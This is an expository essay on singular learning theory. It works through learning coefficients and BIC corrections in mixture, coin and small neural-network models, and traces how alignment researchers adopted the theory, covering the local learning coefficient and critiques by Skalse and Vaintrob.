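The third row needs explaining because Lin's 2011 slides state the BIC penalty as (9/2) log N, but the number beside it, 278.36, uses (8/2) log N. The thesis gives the same number and attributes it to a "model dimension" of 8, but the model has nine parameters and seven dimensions. A 3 × 3 table of probabilities has eight free numbers, and a mixture of two groups has rank at most 2, which removes one dimension by forcing the determinant to be zero. Lin's comparison therefore understates the BIC's error, which is 7.6 rather than 5.2 when all nine parameters are counted.

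The value 7/2 is therefore half the dimension of the set of tables. A statistician who noticed that two of the nine parameters are redundant could have used the BIC with d = 7 and got 275.91 without algebraic geometry.

The support for 7/2 as the right coefficient comes from the proof, not from this comparison. All three approximations omit a constant, and at a single sample size a wrong coefficient can compensate for the omission. Replacing 7/2 with 5/2, for example, would give an estimate of 271.03, which is closer to the exact value.

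The theory does more work when the truth is special. Lin's result for the whole model, reached after a long case analysis, is:

| True table | λ |
|---|---|
| Rank 1 (visits and recovery time independent) | 5/2 |
| Rank 2, without the zero patterns below | 7/2 |
| Rank 2, one zero in a 2 × 2 block | 4 |
| Rank 2, two diagonally opposite zeros in a 2 × 2 block | 9/2 |

(The blocks may use any two rows and any two columns, and their other entries must be nonzero. A table that has both patterns belongs in the last row.)

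The first row shows why the theorem takes a minimum over the fiber. Write r and s for the overall row and column probabilities. Then

$$p_{ij}=r_i s_j+t(1-t)(a_i-c_i)(b_j-d_j)$$

If the truth is independent, r and s must take their true values, which fixes four parameters, and the last term must vanish. It vanishes if the groups have the same row probabilities (two equations) or the same column probabilities (also two), or if one group is empty (one equation). In his 2012 talk, Lin works out the case of two identical groups of equal size, where the RLCT is 4 + 2 = 6, with order 2. Where a group is empty, the RLCT is 4 + 1 = 5, so this part of the fiber determines λ = 5/2.

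The rows with zeros show the opposite effect. Probabilities cannot be negative, so a zero in the table forces some of the groups' probabilities to be zero. Without zeros, the fiber of a rank-2 table is two-dimensional. One zero of the kind listed reduces it to a curve, and two opposite zeros reduce it to isolated points, where all nine parameters count.

The case of independence matters most for the question Evans, Gilula and Guttman asked about these patients in 1989, which was whether hidden groups are needed to explain the data. The independence model is regular, with four parameters and λ = 2. If it is true, the larger model's penalty is only ½ log N greater, whereas the BIC with nine parameters makes the difference (5/2) log N. For these patients, both penalties lead to the same conclusion. The formula in Lin's thesis for independence models gives an exact free energy of 286.18, so the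 data favor two hidden groups by a factor of about 440,000, and every estimate in the earlier table also favors two groups.

Because λ depends on the unknown true distribution, Lin and Russell Steele proposed scoring each distribution q in the model by its fit plus the penalty for its own λ and θ, and taking the best score. For the patients, the best independent table scores 290.2 and the best rank-2 table 275.9. They conjectured that this criterion is consistent, meaning it selects the right model as the data grow.

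Models with an exact formula for every sample size allow a cleaner test than a single table, because one can measure how the free energy grows. Rao's 2026 paper *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* does this for linear models with Gaussian noise. In regression of rank r, where d coefficients affect the predictions through only r independent combinations, λ is r/2. Rao proved and checked numerically that the BIC is off by (d/2 − λ) log n, as the theory predicts. In another model, which describes data as combinations of vectors from a "dictionary", adding redundant vectors that span the same space changes the BIC but not the leading term of the log marginal likelihood. These results confirm the correction for redundant parameters but provide little evidence about flat minima, which do not arise when the parameters enter linearly.

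### Is it complexity?

The word "complexity" can be misleading, as the coin models show. M3 describes the same distributions as M2, the coin with one unknown bias, but has one more parameter. Yet for 53 heads in 100 tosses, M3 has the higher marginal likelihood, 3.26 × 10^-31 compared with 1.17 × 10^-31 for M2.

The reason is again that M3's prior favors nearly fair coins. If t and ω are uniform, the probability of heads p has the density −log|2p − 1|, which is infinite at p = 1/2. M3 puts about 73% of its prior probability between 0.32 and 0.68, compared with 36% for M2. At p = 0.53, the density is 2.8 for M3 and 1 for M2. The ratio of their marginal likelihoods is also 2.8. Had the coin landed heads 80 times, M3's marginal likelihood would have been only about half of M2's. If we gave M2 the prior −log|2p − 1|, the two models would have the same marginal likelihood on every data set.

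So M3 is no simpler than M2. It puts more prior probability on nearly fair coins, which is an advantage on these data. The learning coefficient λ is 1/2 for both models whatever the coin's bias (leaving aside coins that always land the same way). The models differ in θ if the true coin is fair, and otherwise only in the constant.

In other cases λ itself depends on the parametrization. An example is the earlier coin with probability 1/2 + ω³, with ω uniform over the range that produces every coin in M2. If the true coin is fair, λ is 1/6, a third of M2's value. If it is biased, λ is 1/2 in both models. The prior again concentrates near the fair coin, this time steeply enough to change the exponent. Changing coordinates would not affect λ if we converted the prior too, but people usually choose a simple prior for whatever parameters they have, so the choice of parameters matters.

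A low λ therefore means that a large share of the prior lies close to the truth, as measured by K. Its value depends on the parametrization, the prior and the true distribution, so a set of distributions alone does not determine it.

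## Why neural networks are singular, and how alignment researchers took up the theory

Neural networks are singular for much the same reason as M3, the coin with a hidden flip: one parameter can make another irrelevant. A network with a single hidden unit is enough to show this:

$$y=a\tanh(bx)+\text{noise}$$

Here x is the input, b is the weight into the hidden unit, and a is the weight out of it. The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1 and is close to the identity near zero. The noise is Gaussian with variance 1.

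Gietelink Oldenziel (2021), in *Singular Information Geometry*, uses this example and notes that its Fisher matrix is degenerate when ab = 0. If a = 0, the output is zero whatever b is, so no amount of data can determine b. If b = 0, the hidden unit always outputs zero, so no amount of data can determine a. Everywhere else the matrix is positive definite, as long as the inputs vary. The model is still not identifiable there, because changing the signs of both a and b leaves the function the same.

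To find the learning coefficient we need K, which for this kind of noise is half the mean squared difference between the true function and the network's. Pepin Lehalleur (2024), in *Singular learning theory*, gives this formula for regression models in general. Suppose first that the true function is zero, so that y is pure noise. Then, for small b,

$$K(a,b)=\tfrac12a^2\,\mathbb E\left[\tanh^2(bx)\right]\approx\tfrac12\,a^2b^2\,\mathbb E[x^2]$$

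This is the monomial a²b² times a factor that does not vanish, so λ = 1/2 and θ = 2, as for M3 with a fair coin. The BIC's penalty for two parameters would correspond to λ = 1.

If the true function is not zero, only two parameter values produce it, (a, b) and (−a, −b), and K curves upward in every direction around each. So λ = 1 and θ = 1, and the BIC is right. (Gietelink Oldenziel's slides state that λ is below d/2 for every singular model. This case is a counterexample.)

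The distinction is less sharp in practice. If a and b are both 0.1 and the inputs have variance 1, K at the zero function is about 0.00005. The evidence against the zero function therefore takes about 20,000 observations to add up to 1, and until then the free energy grows roughly as if the true function were zero.

Lin's fiber ideals give the same answer. Suppose the input takes only finitely many values, all nonzero. The outputs are then Gaussian with means a·tanh(bxᵢ), so the network is one of Lin's regularly parametrized models. Each mean is ab times a nonvanishing factor, so the fiber ideal is ⟨ab⟩ when the true function is zero.

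Larger networks have more redundancies. Many use the ReLU function, which is zero for negative inputs and the identity for positive ones. If we double the weights into a ReLU unit and halve the weights out of it, the network computes the same function. The architecture guarantees such symmetries, so Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, calls them "boring" in the podcast interview *31 - Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (AXRP, 2024). The interesting degeneracies appear only at some parameters, such as those where ab = 0, or where two hidden units have the same incoming weights and only the sum of their outgoing weights matters.

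Lin did not work out examples like these in his expositions from 2011 to 2013, which use hidden-variable models such as the coins and the table of patients. His 2023 announcement of a summit on the theory and alignment lists deep neural networks and mixture models among the models with "hidden states" that the theory covers.

### How the theory reached alignment

Alignment researchers seem to have learned the theory mostly from Watanabe's books and Murfet's group, and only a little from Lin. Gietelink Oldenziel gave his talk in May 2021, and its slides are on the website of the Topos Institute, where Lin later worked. He ended by asking whether one could calculate λ for a large network from its parts. He does not cite Lin, and his only references are a physics paper and *Deep learning is singular, and that's good* (2020), by Murfet, Susan Wei and colleagues.

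Murfet, an algebraic geometer, came to the subject through Watanabe's 2009 textbook. He mentions Lin once in the interview, as an exception in a small community that was otherwise mostly Watanabe, his students and a few collaborators. Gietelink Oldenziel emailed him to ask whether the theory could help with alignment, and Murfet at first replied that he did not think so. By mid-2023 he had changed his mind and was proposing to study how structure develops in a network during training, by analogy with developmental biology. Jesse Hoogland, who works with him on this program, says in AXRP's *38.2 - Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024) that Murfet "really put forth this agenda".

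The Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit began on 19 June 2023. The Topos Institute streamed a week of tutorials, and a week of research talks followed in Berkeley. The organizers' post on the forum LessWrong, *Singularities against the Singularity*, lists Lin as a speaker along with Murfet, Wei, Gietelink Oldenziel and Hoogland. The organizers hoped to teach alignment researchers the theory and to build tools for detecting abrupt changes during training. Lin's talk covered his later research rather than introducing singular learning theory.

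Two written introductions reached many of the same readers. Hoogland's *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* draws on Watanabe, an online seminar and a master's thesis by Murfet's student Liam Carroll. It does not mention Lin. Carroll's *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory* (2023) opens a sequence of posts written for the summit. He lists Lin's thesis under "Other theses studying SLT", but the sequence is based on Watanabe's work and his own thesis.

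Lin's work is more visible among mathematicians. Pepin Lehalleur, an algebraic geometer who works on the theory with Murfet, includes the thesis in the references for his 2024 lectures. Windisch lists it directly after Watanabe's two textbooks for the 2026 course at Leuven, which is not about alignment, and calls it "well-structured and good to read". *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) cites both the thesis and the alignment community's papers, and *Estimation of calculation errors and resolution of singularities* (2026) cites the thesis and Lin's 2017 article. People still use his texts as references, but these lists and citations do not show that his methods shaped the alignment research.

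### The local learning coefficient

Murfet's group and its collaborators needed a version of λ for one trained network. Watanabe's λ describes a whole model, and calculating it for even one architecture could require a doctoral student's work. The local learning coefficient depends only on the loss at parameters near the trained weights w*. If the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of the loss at w* shrinks like ε^λ, up to logarithmic factors, then λ is the local learning coefficient at w*. Murfet says his group made explicit an idea that was implicit in Watanabe's work.

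One can estimate this number without resolving any singularity. Suppose we draw nearby parameters at random, with probability proportional to e^(−tε), where ε is now the amount by which a parameter's loss exceeds the loss at w*. The average excess loss is then

$$\frac{\int_0^\infty \varepsilon\,e^{-t\varepsilon}\,\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}\,d\varepsilon}{\int_0^\infty e^{-t\varepsilon}\,\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}\,d\varepsilon}=\frac{\lambda}{t}$$

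so multiplying the average by t gives λ. The hard part is drawing the parameters. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2025), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, propose an estimator that can handle large networks. It uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which takes gradient steps with random noise added, and a further term keeps the parameters close to w*.

The group also compares the free energy of different regions of parameter space. For a region around a local minimum with average loss L and local learning coefficient λ, it is approximately

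$$N L+\lambda\log N$$

Murfet gives the example of a loss function with ten variables and several kinds of minimum. Near one minimum, the loss rises like a sum of ten squares, so λ = 5. Near another, it rises like a sum of eight, so λ = 4. Suppose the loss at the second minimum is higher by 0.001. Ignoring constants, the two free energies are equal when 0.001 N = log N, at about 9,100 observations. Below that number, the Bayesian posterior concentrates near the second minimum, which is less accurate but more degenerate. Above it, the posterior shifts to the first. Researchers call such a shift a phase transition, and Carroll's sequence demonstrates examples in small ReLU networks.

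The best check of the estimator uses deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices in a row without a function like tanh in between. Miki Aoyagi had derived their exact learning coefficients. Lau and colleagues applied the estimator to deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, and Murfet describes the estimates at that scale as relatively accurate. He had expected the method to fail on large models and regards its success as unexplained. He also warns that deep linear networks are less degenerate than ordinary ones in important ways. No exact values are available for language models, so he trusts changes in the estimate more than the estimate itself.

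Changes in the local learning coefficient do seem to mark stages in training. Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues (2025) divide the training of transformers with about three million parameters into four or five stages, most of them hard to see in the loss. In *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) interpret grokking, in which a network that has memorized its training data suddenly starts to generalize, as a move between regions with different local learning coefficients.

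Researchers have since applied the coefficient and related methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a reward model with 9 billion. According to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), nobody had compared the results at this scale with an independently identified mechanism, or distinguished the estimate from the Fisher information. The Fisher information measures only ordinary curvature, so if it explained the results equally well, they would be no evidence that singularities matter.

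### Bayesian theory and gradient descent

Nobody trains large networks by Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner weighs all parameters at once, so a region's large volume increases its weight. Gradient descent follows a single path from its starting point and may never come near the region with the lowest free energy. Watanabe's N is also the number of observations, not the number of training steps. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) notes that theoretical support for the RLCT is limited to the Bayesian setting, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it "a central open question" whether the theory also predicts what gradient descent finds. Hoogland says the missing link between Bayesian learning and gradient descent is his biggest source of doubt.

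Murfet accepts the gap and does not expect anyone to close it soon. In one small network his group studied, a toy model of how networks store more features than they have dimensions, gradient descent did behave as the Bayesian theory predicts. He also points out that the local learning coefficient has a meaning of its own, since it describes how the loss responds to small changes in the weights. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) similarly treats the neighborhood of each point on the training path as a small Bayesian model. This is a good defense of the coefficient as a measurement, but it does not help predict where training will end up.

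Joar Skalse, who attended the summit, is less worried about this gap, since he thinks gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling in practice. His complaint in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) is that a low λ need not mean a simple function. He proposes a model with 15 parameters:

$$f(x)=\theta_1+\theta_2\theta_3\,x+\theta_4\theta_5\theta_6\,x^2+\theta_7\cdots\theta_{10}\,x^3+\theta_{11}\cdots\theta_{15}\,x^4$$

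Skalse argues that this model favors complicated functions such as x⁴ over simple ones, because more directions in parameter space leave them unchanged.

The example does not work as intended. If the inputs are spread over an interval, each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2 to λ, whether or not its true value is zero, so λ is 5/2 for both the constant function 1 and x⁴. The order θ is 11 for the constant and 7 for x⁴, so the theory slightly favors the constant. Skalse is still right that the choice of parameters can favor one distribution over another for no good reason, as the earlier coin with probability 1/2 + ω³ shows.

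In the discussion below the post, Murfet largely agreed. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with too many parameters *can* generalize, but not why neural networks do so on real data. He also acknowledged that some readers had concluded that it settled the second question.

Dmitry Vaintrob's objection would apply even if training were perfectly Bayesian. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning, but not the thermodynamic theory*, he accepts that the theory is exact for a fixed network with enough data. But he argues that the amount of data needed may be exponential in the number of parameters, and that real networks are rarely exactly singular. The tanh network with a = b = 0.1 is a small example of the second problem, since its eventual λ of 1 is a poor guide to its behavior over the first 20,000 observations.

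Vaintrob claims that the predictions fail "already to first order" in two cases. One is a network that learns modular addition (adding numbers as on a clock face). He says a different theory correctly predicts that each neuron's weights in this network look like random draws from a fixed distribution. The main term of the free energy comes from that distribution, not from a singularity, and it need not be a rational number, whereas λ is always rational.

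The other is approximating a large weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. Singular learning theory gives a clear answer if the matrix has a few large singular values (which measure its strength in different directions) and the rest are exactly zero. In real networks, the singular values tend to fall off gradually, so more of them become distinguishable from zero as data accumulate, and the effective number of parameters keeps changing. The argument is plausible, although the post leaves out much of the calculation.

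*Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, an earlier hackathon project, provides some evidence against Vaintrob's view. It tested networks with about 500 to 8,000 neurons and found estimated coefficients within a factor of two of the theoretical values for an idealized network. This does not refute Vaintrob, because an estimate can be roughly right at one amount of data without stabilizing as the theory requires. He also thinks highly of the experiments, but advises describing them in terms of free energy and other quantities from physics, which make sense with or without singularities. Murfet himself says that in the toy-model experiments the constant terms of the free energy, which the large-sample theory ignores, were not negligible.

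### Lin on alignment and relative information

In the summit announcement, Lin describes alignment as getting an AI system to do what we want in a way that respects our preferences and ethical principles, even if it is more intelligent than we are. He thinks it is useful to understand the structure of the knowledge inside such a system and how that structure arises. He writes that this understanding "will not solve AI alignment on its own", but that significant progress will probably require breakthroughs in this area.

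His talk at the summit, *All You Need Is Relative Information*, was about relative information, his name for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In the abstract, he says that singular learning theory taught him how important relative information is. The slides (Lin, 2023) are mostly about two newer projects. One derives learning rules for spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in pulses, by minimizing relative information per unit of time. The other looks for an algebraic definition of relative information that might extend beyond statistics.

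Lin returned to the second project in an October 2024 talk, *Singular learning, relative information and the dual numbers*. Dual numbers have the form a + bε, where ε² = 0. Multiplying 1 + bε by 1 + dε gives 1 + (b + d)ε, so the coefficients of ε add, as relative information does for independent variables. Lin constructs relative information, up to a constant factor, from maps into the dual numbers that preserve this kind of structure.

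Lin's practical proposals for AI safety focus on formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification. In *Formal AI-assisted code specification and synthesis* (2024), he presents a plan by the Topos Institute and the organization Atlas Computing to make verification much more common, as "our best bet" for protecting society's technical systems against attacks by people or AI. In *Safety by Shared Synthesis* (2024), he argues that verification has been too expensive for most infrastructure, and that AI could make it widespread "in years not decades". Neither talk's abstract mentions singular learning theory.
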